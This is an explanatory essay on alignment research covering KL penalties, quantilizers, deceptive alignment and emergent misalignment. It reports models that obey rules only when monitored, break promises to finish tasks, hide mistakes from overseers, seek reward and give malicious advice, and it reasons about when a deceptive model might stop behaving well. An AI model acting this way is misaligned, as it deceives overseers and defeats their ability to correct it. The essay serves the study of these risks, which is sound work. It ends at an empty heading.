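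Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can produce new solutions if training lasts long enough and the tasks are unfamiliar enough. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, suggests that training makes success more reliable on tasks the base model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond its ability.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests why earlier studies could have missed the gains. During training, a model learned to solve some problems that it could not solve before in 256 attempts, but continued training on easier problems made it lose other solutions. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the model could solve a wider range of problems than the base model.

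New solutions can also come from combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens individual steps the model can already take, which enables long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems became better at chains of three problems. A model with four billion weights got 69.4% of these longer chains right, compared with 40.3% after training without the pairs.

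A model's earlier training still limits what reinforcement learning can select. In *Select and Improve* (2026), some models first learned to solve small synthetic maths problems by working forwards, others by working backwards, and others by choosing randomly between the two. Reinforcement learning then improved each strategy on the type of problem that suited it. Models that had learned only one strategy stopped improving at about 50% or 60% accuracy on harder problems, because they had no better strategy to switch to. Similarly, if an assistant had learned both frank and evasive ways of handling a mistake, the ratings would determine which one training reinforced.

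The studies disagree about how much training adds, but even if it adds nothing new, that is only limited reassurance. A behaviour counts as already present if it appears once in a few hundred attempts. If a base model hides mistakes in one reply out of 200 and training raises this to nine out of ten, the model has gained no new ability by this standard. Checking the base model would help only if developers sampled enough replies to notice the rare plan and knew that training would favour it.

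### Choosing among the better familiar plans

Designers can also limit how much more likely a plan becomes. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that does this. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes the problem with an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan. If its task is to make money on the stock market, it ignores whether its plan would cause a crash.

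A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as the plans people would normally choose. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random from those, weighted by how common each is in the base distribution. With q = 1%, it behaves roughly as if it had drawn 100 ordinary plans and chosen the best.

Because the plans it keeps made up a fraction q of the original probability, each becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before. This gives a limit on expected cost, for any cost that is never negative:

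expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If ordinary plans cause a serious accident one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most one time in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designers forgot to include accidents in the score, and even if the plans that cause accidents score highest.

The same limit restricts how much good the quantilizer can do. One critic considers the idea a failure because a quantilizer achieves roughly what a perfect planner could with only log₂(1/q) bits to specify its strategy. With q = 1%, that is fewer than seven bits. To find a brilliant plan that people would choose once in a million times, an agent needs a q of one in a million, but the limit then allows a one-in-a-million accident to become certain.

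### A penalty for departing from the base policy

Developers of language models more often use a softer constraint, the penalty for changing the model's original behaviour discussed earlier under sycophancy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the trained and original models, and it is subtracted from the average reward. The model being trained can therefore make a plan more likely if the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty.

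Under the best policy, shifting a little probability from one plan to another can't bring any further gain. This means that reward − β ln(new probability/base probability) must be the same for every plan. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. A plan with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, but any other plan can become common if its reward is high enough.

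Suppose a plan has a base probability of one in a million, and its reward is 10 points higher than that of every other plan.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Factor by which the odds rise | New probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 changes the plan from rare to nearly certain. Switching completely to a one-in-a-million plan means diverging from the original distribution by about 13.8 nats. At β = 1 the penalty for this is 13.8 points of reward, more than the 10 the plan gains, but at β = 0.5 it is only 6.9. A quantilizer with q = 1% would choose the plan at most one time in 10,000, whatever its reward.

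*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the same formula as a Bayesian calculation, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Prior odds of one in a million are a disadvantage of about 20 bits. A reward advantage of 10 points supplies about 14 bits of evidence at β = 1 and 29 bits at β = 0.5. A flaw in the reward counts for as much as a real benefit, because the reward is not really evidence that a plan is good.

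*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula describes the best possible policy, which actual training only approximates. Yue and colleagues trained a model with a very weak penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) for departing from the base model. Its first-attempt accuracy was similar to that of a model trained without the penalty, but it solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts. So the penalty did not preserve the base model's range of solutions.

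Finding a penalty strength that works can also be hard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, report that once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, a fixed penalty for each piece of text no longer restrained it. With a penalty strong enough to restrain it, the agent never learned anything useful. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the agent's total KL divergence over a whole conversation.

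### When the base policy is itself a prediction

Cohen and colleagues' main result concerns a deeper problem. Designers want to keep an agent's behaviour close to that of people they trust, but in practice they can only keep it close to a model's predictions of what those people would do.

An agent can be close to a model of a person, and the model close to the person, without the agent being close to the person. Suppose a careful bookkeeper would never forge a signature. A model trained on years of her work can't completely rule out forgery, so it gives forgery a probability of one in 20,000. The divergence of her behaviour from this prediction is tiny. An assistant that forges one signature in 20,000 matches the model exactly, but its divergence from the bookkeeper is infinite because it does something she would never do.

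This gap matters most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter ones. For every hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then predicts whatever would earn the agent the most reward. The two fit past data equally well, so no amount of it can favour one over the other.

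If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the predictor has to give the altered hypothesis at least 1/2³⁰, or about one billionth, of the weight of the original. A reward-seeking agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then switching to a plan with nearly the highest reward. The total penalty for switching is at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, whether the agent then takes ten more actions or ten million.

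More training data hardly helps, because it covers only events that have already happened, and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral both played the student and served as the agent's base policy. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agents had a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

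With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used very little, because after several empty lines in a row, a model predicts another. With 10 nats, the agent could only partly establish the same pattern.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can settle on behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who says, for example, "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent probably moved more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the base model had learned to predict, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model itself. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the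 base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

A silent teacher is very different from an agent that takes control of its own reward, the danger the theory describes. The experiment showed that an agent can easily steer a predictor into a simple pattern that people would not follow. It didn't show that the plans with the highest reward are usually simple, which the full argument also requires. Real networks are also not ideal Bayesian predictors, so they may assign strange behaviour a higher or lower probability than the theory assumes.

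Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious predictor as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible. If three plausible hypotheses about the bookkeeper put the chance of forgery at 1%, 0.1% and zero, the cautious predictor uses zero, so no finite budget allows the agent to forge. Any leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. They proved that, with high probability, staying close to this predictor keeps the agent at least as close to the trusted person. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and an agent that asks for help whenever a situation is new would sometimes be slow or useless.

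### How familiar steps add up

An agent can also carry out an unfamiliar plan using only familiar steps. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and at each one the base model would take the required action half the time. No single action is unusual, but the base model would complete the whole plan only about once in a million attempts, the same probability as in the table above. Making one action certain moves the agent only 0.69 nats away from the base model, but making all 20 certain moves it 13.8 nats.

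For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the total divergence instead of the average per word. When they kept the 20-nat budget fixed in their experiment and made the conversations longer, the average fell, but the agent's replies were empty more often, because it could use the same budget to establish its silence and then benefit from it for longer. The guarantee for quantilizers weakens in the same way if a designer applies it to each step separately. With q = 1% at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions could become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely.

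Designers can't rule out strange plans just by forbidding improbable sequences, because the exact wording of any long, ordinary letter is also extremely improbable.

The paperwork assistant could do harm in this way. In training, different users asked it to receive letters from the tax office on their behalf, archive old correspondence, keep the monthly summary to one page, or renew its authority to act for them. If it does all of these things for the elderly user, he no longer sees the letters that mention his lost £400, can't easily find the records, and has given the assistant authority to act for him for another year. An overseer who checked each action separately might approve all of them.

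A patchwork of habits might produce this combination by chance, but a planner could choose it for its result. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine familiar parts in new ways. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and used new arrangements of operations. They learned arrangements that split the work evenly before they learned long, lopsided ones, some of which remained unreliable. These puzzles don't test whether models combine social and administrative actions as readily as arithmetic operations.

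### Familiar plans that are not kind

Even a planner that never left its training distribution could treat people badly, since human text is full of plans for hiding mistakes, shifting blame and flattering people in charge. Suppose that 20% of the bookkeepers in the assistant's training text would leave the missed refund out of their summaries, and that overseers rate those summaries highest. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks only from the best-rated 1% of plans, so it hides the refund every time. Its guarantee allows harm to become up to 100 times as common, so it permits this rise from 20% to 100%.

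These constraints can therefore help with harms that people almost never cause, but they give little protection against ordinary dishonesty. To prevent that, designers would need a base policy that is already kind. They could build one from the work of bookkeepers known to admit their mistakes, instead of from everything people have written. But in situations that no bookkeeper has faced, they would still have to rely on a prediction of what an honest one would do.

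## Do simplicity, speed and training history favour hidden goals?

A base policy built from the work of honest bookkeepers would limit what the paperwork assistant does, but not why it does it. The assistant could copy an honest bookkeeper for years because good ratings advance a goal of its own. This is deceptive alignment, and the ratings can't reveal it while good behaviour serves that goal.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) borrows a comparison from Cotra in which a child inherits a huge company and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want to keep the child happy, and some want control of the company for their own purposes. Hubinger's best guess is that training will by default produce a model of the last kind.

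In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives three requirements for this. The model must understand that it is being trained and what earns reward. It must care about what happens after the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to earn reward. And it must conclude that earning reward now will bring it, or other AIs, power later. The version of the assistant that wants to run on as many computers as possible could meet all three, since good ratings would lead to its release on thousands of machines.

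Each requirement could go unmet. David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists four properties that deceptive alignment requires, starting with goal-directed behaviour. A network that had learned only a patchwork of habits, for example, would have no overall goal for good behaviour to serve.

### Three models that behave well

Hubinger compares three models that all behave perfectly in training. He assumes that developers train on so many awkward cases that no model can do well without fully understanding what the developers want. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built into it. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that goal, so it aims to find out what the developers want and then do it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and does what the developers want to survive training.

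He illustrates them with three people who follow the Bible, an analogy he credits to Shlegeris. Jesus follows it because, in Christian belief, he wants what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he is determined to find out what it tells him to do and do it. Blaise Pascal would rather get on with his own studies, but he follows it to avoid going to hell.

The niceness predictor and the approval predictor both resemble Luther, because they act on a prediction about people instead of a built-in list of good deeds, but they point to different things. Hubinger's example of a bad pointer is a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. If it saw a human first, it will keep following that human however much it learns about ducks. Similarly, an approval predictor that learns its overseers are mistaken will still aim for their ratings. A niceness predictor points to what a kind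 person would do, so it matches Hubinger's corrigible model only if the trainers want kindness.

Hubinger's analysis assumes that enough awkward cases would correct a bad pointer. That assumption fails in the missed refund example, where the overseers reward the wrong answer. A deceptive model would omit the refund in training, just as an approval predictor would. In the earlier calculation, a single predictable mistake in 10,000 comparisons gave the niceness predictor a penalty of about 15 bits, which a deceptive model would avoid.

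### If the order of learning matters

Hubinger doesn't know how path-dependent training is, so he analyses two extremes. With high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, as happened with the copies of BERT. The outcome then depends on how many changes each kind of model requires and how much each change improves performance.

All three paths start from a model with rough proxies, aims that correlate with reward but don't quite match it, such as going right in the coin game. Training improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together. To become internally aligned, the model needs perfect proxies before it understands its own training, so that deception would gain it nothing. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely for a complex goal, because each refinement of a proxy brings a smaller gain than the last, while knowledge of the world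 is still improving performance a great deal.

More probably, the model will learn more about what its trainers want than its proxies capture. Gradient descent can then replace the proxies with a pointer to what the model has learned, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer could be slightly wrong in many ways. It might pick out whatever a certain person says, or whatever the head of the company says, and each error lowers reward until training corrects it.

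Gradient descent could also close the gap by lengthening a proxy goal's time horizon. A model whose goal was to collect gold coins in the current level would now have the goal of collecting them indefinitely. If it understands its training, it then has a reason to use everything it has learned about its trainers' wishes, because satisfying them keeps it in use until it can collect coins freely. When it learns something new about those wishes, it can act on it immediately, without training having to correct a pointer. Hubinger considers this the most likely of the three because it is a short, simple change with a large gain.

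But the change has to happen in small steps, each of which raises the reward. Extending a goal from one day to two doesn't raise the reward if the model doesn't yet reason from the longer goal to good behaviour in training. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection but doesn't rule the change out, because people have also argued wrongly that eyes couldn't evolve gradually. He adds that if a model's aims are a messy set of habits focused on the current task, it may be easier to redirect the model towards similar aims than towards a distant goal.

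A long-term goal might instead form before the model understands its training, when it can't yet use good behaviour as a strategy for reaching that goal. An assistant that neglected a tax form to look for spare computers would get a low rating, and training would weaken the goal. The goals that survive this period lead to good work anyway, such as keeping every user's records in order for ever. Such a goal could still motivate deception later. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but he thinks developers could make it less likely by looking for situations that expose long-term goals before the model understands its training.

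Language models complicate Hubinger's picture of crude proxies that improve slowly. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that a model learns very early, in pretraining, what helpfulness and honesty mean, which makes these concepts more likely to shape its motives. But pretraining also teaches the model how training works, though not necessarily that this applies to itself, so it isn't clear whether it will first develop good aims or an understanding of its own situation.

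### If only the finished model matters

If training has low path dependence, similar training runs reach essentially the same model whatever happens along the way. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards thinking that it does. He cited the similarity between SGD and a Bayesian sampler, and grokking, in which a network makes little progress on an arithmetic task for a long time and then finds the exact algorithm. If he is right, we can predict the result of training from properties of the finished model. The properties he considers are simplicity and speed.

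For the simplicity argument, he divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a general procedure for finding good plans, and a goal. All three kinds of model need roughly the same knowledge and procedure, so only the goals differ in length. An internally aligned model needs a full description of what its trainers want, and a corrigible one needs a pointer that always leads to that description. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, so it needs only the shortest one available. The assistant can reason from the goal "run on more computers" and its knowledge of training that it should be patient, correct the form and apologise, so its weights don't need to contain these rules.

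The more complex the trainers' wishes are, the larger this advantage becomes, because the deceptive model's goal stays the same length. Carlsmith agrees that deceptive models can probably have simpler goals, but he doubts that the saving is large. A model with a trillion weights already represents thousands of concepts such as honesty, and a deceptive model needs those concepts too if it is to satisfy its trainers. He compares the saving with the cost of the extra reasoning that deception requires:

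| What Carlsmith estimates | Amount | Share of the model's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weights needed to represent honesty from scratch | At most 1 million of 1 trillion | 0.0001% |
| Weights needed to point to one of 2⁵⁰ existing concepts | About 50 of 1 trillion | 0.000000005% |
| Steps needed to work out why to behave well | At least 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% |

He stresses that these are toy calculations. Whether the saving is negligible depends on why training favours simplicity. If a shorter goal helps only by freeing weights for other uses, 50 weights in a trillion hardly matter. But for the idealised learner that halves a mechanism's probability with every extra bit, saving 50 bits makes a mechanism about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The very small networks described earlier behaved somewhat like that learner. It isn't known whether a large model behaves this way during fine-tuning, when it already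 has its concepts.

As Mallen and Shlegeris pointed out, comparing goals alone leaves out the machinery needed to pursue them. Suppose that selecting the concept of kindness takes 20 bits, as before, and the shortest long-term goal takes 5. The deceptive model then needs 15 fewer bits, which favours it by about 33,000 to 1. It keeps that advantage if, as Hubinger assumes, it can use its general planning ability to work out how to serve its goal through good behaviour, without extra machinery. If it needs 20 bits of extra machinery, it is 5 bits behind, and the odds are 32 to 1 against it.

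Arguments from simplicity can also be circular. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that any set of prior probabilities can count as a preference for simplicity, because we can always choose a language that gives the most likely outcomes the shortest descriptions. Carlsmith warns against using "simple" to mean "likely" in this way. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) accepts that Mingard and colleagues identified a particular simplicity bias in networks, but describes this as only a starting point for explaining how networks generalise.

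Carlsmith also doubts the argument's predictions. If training strongly favoured the shortest long-term goal, it might produce a model that wanted as much hydrogen as possible, even if hydrogen had never come up in its tasks. One could reply that concepts used in training become easier to turn into goals, but the concepts used most are the intended goal and the reward, so this reply also supports the alternatives to deception.

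### The cost of working out why to behave

A kind assistant can start on the tax form at once, but a deceptive one first has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do the form well. Hubinger and Carlsmith agree that this extra computation counts against deceptive models, and Carlsmith guesses that it outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. By his figures, deception uses 0.1% of the computation to save 0.0001% of the weights. This comparison assumes that a given share of computation matters about as much as the same share of weights, which need not be true.

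The slowdown might also be smaller than he estimates. His calculation uses a network that runs through its layers once per input and can't do anything useful until it has finished reasoning about why to behave. A model that writes 2,000 words of reasoning about a tax form could decide why to behave in one sentence, or do that reasoning in parallel with the task.

Deciding when to stop behaving well is probably harder. Carlsmith compares a deceptive model to someone planning a crime in a country where the police watch everyone, control much of the news and constantly set traps. A model that rarely checks for a chance to escape human control may miss a real one, but constant checking leaves less computation for its work and may reduce its reward. Developers could make this trade-off harder for the model by setting more convincing traps or giving it less time.

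Hubinger doubts that developers can favour speed very strongly without hurting performance. He cites an experiment that trained translation models of different sizes. The smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text, and larger ones did better. He infers that simple algorithms generalise better than fast ones on real-world data, so developers who want models that generalise well will move away from speed. This is indirect evidence, because a smaller network has fewer weights as well as doing less computation. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of weights an algorithm uses, and by that measure the result could be evidence against favouring simplicity too.

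Carlsmith thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter. A training process that tolerates slightly imperfect models may not respond to a difference of 0.1%, and decisions such as when to stop training could matter more. Overall, he estimates a probability of about 25% that a model will do well in training largely as a way to gain power. This estimate assumes a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation and has been trained by ordinary methods on varied, lengthy tasks. He calls the number a gut feeling, and he bases it more on the hazy counting argument he defended against Belrose and Pope than on simplicity.

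In his talk, Hubinger asks how many bits of extra selection developers would need to make a non-deceptive model the more likely result, rather than giving a probability. If they need 10, combining several models might be enough, but if they need 10,000, they may have to redesign training. Carlsmith points out that training can supply 100 bits quickly, since 100 updates might each halve the number of remaining goals. But updates can do this only if the goals lead to different rewards, and a competent deceptive model gets the same reward whatever its goal is.

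### Can an idle goal survive?

Hubinger concludes that a deceptive model's goal will stay fixed, because the model's reward doesn't depend on its goal and changing the goal therefore wouldn't improve performance. Carlsmith reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on an objection he heard from Katja Grace. If nothing in training keeps the goal fixed, small penalties on the weights or other side effects of training could change it. A model that expected this would have less reason to behave well for the sake of its present goal.

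Gradient descent keeps changing a model after the model starts to behave strategically, and it may not be able to improve the model's skills without also affecting its goals. Carlsmith compares this to spending a million years stacking bricks in a desert to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. By the end, he might have different ideas about charity or be obsessed with bricks.

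A deceptive model could save computation by storing the conclusion that it should do good work instead of deriving it each time. But Carlsmith suggests that if the stored conclusion is enough to produce good behaviour, gradient descent might keep it and remove the goal that led to it.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar argument using Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, which treats a motive as a cause of its own survival. A motive affects actions, actions affect reward, and reward affects whether the motive will still influence the AI when people use it. Influence at that stage can then lead to long-term power. The three families of motive described earlier differ in where their aims fall in this chain, with reward-seekers now part of a wider group called fitness-seekers:

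| Kind of motive | What it aims for | Example in the paperwork assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | Various things that tend to lead to reward | Apologising, and keeping summaries cheerful |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or continued influence for its own sake | Getting high ratings |
| Schemer | Something that continued influence makes possible | Running on more computers |

Unlike the other two, a schemer needs some computation that makes it seek reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. Training never uses the part that would make it stop seeking reward, so Redwood Research thinks this part might "atrophy", leaving a fitness-seeker. If the paperwork assistant lost its hidden goal this way, it would become something like an approval predictor, which would not necessarily be kind.

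Developers could also accidentally push in the other direction. They can test for a reward-seeker by truthfully offering the model control over its own training inside an isolated system. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum. But if developers then train the model to pass the test, it may only learn to disbelieve such offers, or they may select a motive that is harder to notice, including a schemer's. Hubinger has the same worry about retraining a model caught deceiving, because making it more cautious about when to misbehave takes a much smaller change than replacing its goal.

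Mallen acknowledges in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that the model leaves out how AIs might change their own motives by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence on those motives. He also expects motives to spread and change among AIs while they are in use, much as culture has shaped human motives that natural selection doesn't explain.

### What reinforcement learning does to strategic reasoning

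Two experiments from 2026 bear on these arguments, although neither directly compares speed with simplicity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing a task even when that means being dishonest, and others learned that it rewards honesty. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

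| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader therefore had much more influence on its behaviour late in the run. In other tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of the model wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. So training still produced models that think about the grader, even though doing so takes extra computation. But Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or to protect another goal. The result doesn't require a hidden long-term goal, because an approval predictor would also behave differently when its beliefs about the grader changed.

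In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues supplied the long-term goal themselves. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, to have the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, to value its own survival as a means to that end, and to treat rules as tools instead of duties. The training also covered how monitoring works, but it included no examples of a model behaving differently when nobody was watching.

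They then used reinforcement learning to make the model follow company rules that conflicted with helping users. In one setting, it had to recommend an expensive plan to customers who were better off with the free one. The researchers monitored every training session, so a model that always obeyed and one that obeyed only under monitoring would have earned the same reward. Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when unmonitored, depending on the setting. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. The hidden motive was fairly kind, since the unmonitored model tended to recommend the cheaper plan.

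A control model without the implanted goal and attitudes went through the same reinforcement learning. In two of the three settings, it then behaved the same way whether or not anyone was monitoring it. In the third, its behaviour differed somewhat, but apparently not because it was reasoning about oversight. The same rewards therefore led to different mechanisms depending on what the model had learned earlier, as high path dependence predicts.

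The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would create such a goal. The researchers also worded the requests to get as much strategic reasoning as possible before reinforcement learning began. The result held fully for one other model and partly for another, but not for the Nemotron family of models. On a separate benchmark, the trained model did not scheme to preserve itself.

After training, the model still reasoned about how obedience would serve its goal in 92% to 100% of the cases in which it obeyed under monitoring. But this reasoning led the model to obey, so it was not idle. The reinforcement learning also lasted only 20 steps, and a much longer run might have made obedience a habit that no longer depended on the goal.

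## What do fine-tuned language models learn, a narrow rule or a general character?

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave their model a hidden goal and then studied how reinforcement learning affected that goal. In a simpler experiment, researchers train a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then see how it behaves elsewhere. The model could learn only the narrow rule, or it could become malicious in general. Both fit the training examples, so the model's behaviour elsewhere shows which one fine-tuning favours.

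Good behaviour is similarly ambiguous. An assistant that is nice in training may have learned only a style of polite phrases and cautious wording. Or it may simulate a character, by predicting what a certain kind of person or AI would say next and writing that. If the character is a kind human, the simulation is a niceness predictor. But a network that can simulate one character can simulate others, and the context may determine which one it uses.

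### From insecure code to robbing a bank

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned if the users in the examples had asked for insecure code. Emergent misalignment also differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets round a model's safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

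Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned.

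Researchers had told a language model to write the wrong answers, so the fine-tuned models might simply have inferred that instruction from the text. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The only feedback was a score, which carries far less information than a written reply. The models still became broadly misaligned, especially a version without safety training. Wang and colleagues concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

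A model that predicts what its overseer will approve of could behave the same way, because an overseer who rewards harmful medical advice will probably like harmful answers to other questions too. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", which fits a simulated character somewhat better. But such reasoning is unreliable evidence of motives. A more informative test would be to change a model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and see whether the malicious answers stop.

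### Forcing a model to learn the narrow rule

If fine-tuning favours the general solution, that solution should be measurably better or easier to reach. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo, Ed Turner and colleagues looked for such an advantage by training models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, and comparing them with models that had become generally misaligned.

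The researchers first tried adding good advice on other subjects to the training data. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When the share was smaller, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

They then added a penalty based on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original. Unlike the penalties described earlier, it applied only to non-medical questions, so the model could change freely when it answered medical ones.

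| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changing other answers | Up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty had to be very strong. With a weaker penalty, the model sometimes seemed to have learned the narrow rule, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the change fine-tuning had made. In those cases, the model had learned the general solution, but the penalty had kept it too weak to notice. Soligo and colleagues therefore compared the general solution with narrow solutions that stayed narrow when scaled up.

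To make the comparison easier, the researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small addition to one layer of the network, so everything the model learned was in that addition. In one version, the addition was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's internal activity. In two others, it was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights.

The researchers called a solution efficient if it reached a low loss with a small addition. They measured an addition's size by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so (3, 4) has a norm of 5. They multiplied each addition by a range of factors and measured the training loss each time. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. The general solution was therefore better on both accuracy and simplicity, whereas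 in the earlier example from singular learning theory, solution A was more accurate and solution B was simpler.

They tested stability by adding noise:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the addition that training produced, y is a random one at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. With ε = 0.6, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. If x and y have the same norm, the result has that norm too, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the test changes the addition's direction but not its size. The loss rose faster for the narrow solutions than for the general ones. A solution whose loss rises slowly as noise is added resembles one with a low local learning coefficient, although Soligo and colleagues did not estimate that coefficient.

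Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The models went back to the general solution. This suggests low path dependence in this case, since starting with the narrow rule did not make the models keep it.

### Why would a malicious model give better bad advice?

Strangely, a generally malicious model fits the medical examples more closely than one trained to be bad only at medicine. When a reader asked why, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that this test sometimes fails.

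Rare failures can raise a model's average loss substantially, because the loss grows rapidly as the probability of the correct word approaches zero. Suppose the general model always gives the next word of the bad advice a probability of 0.9. The narrow model gives it 0.95 when it detects that a question is medical, but it fails to detect 2% of medical questions and then gives the word only 0.001. The narrow model's average probability for the word is higher, about 0.93, but its average loss is 0.27 bits, compared with 0.15 for the general model.

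The reader replied that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could treat doubtful ones as medical with little downside. He suggested instead that training reaches a good version of a simple rule sooner, and stays longer at a poor version of a complicated one. The post does not test either explanation.

A preference for the unconditional rule is unsurprising. Every training example was medical, so limiting the rule to medical questions makes it longer and fits the data no better. But the general solution is surprisingly broad, since a model could have learned to be careless about facts without also learning to admire dictators. Soligo agreed that models generalise misalignment at a higher level than people would expect.

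The general solution also changed the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one, measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution whose outputs stay close to the original model's. But this experiment used imitation, and training favoured a small change to the weights that caused a large change in behaviour. This makes sense if the model had already learned most of what general misalignment requires during pretraining.

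These results are relevant to the earlier example of a kind assistant that learns to leave out losses its overseers cannot see. That exception takes few bits to describe, but the assistant might still not learn it. When bad medical advice was a small share of the training data, the model failed to learn the exception, even though it was perfectly consistent and "medical" is an easy category. An assistant whose overseers reward concealment in 3% of cases might similarly stay honest. Much longer training could still teach it the exception, and if concealment were more common, the assistant might become dishonest in general.

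### Does emergent misalignment survive closer checks?

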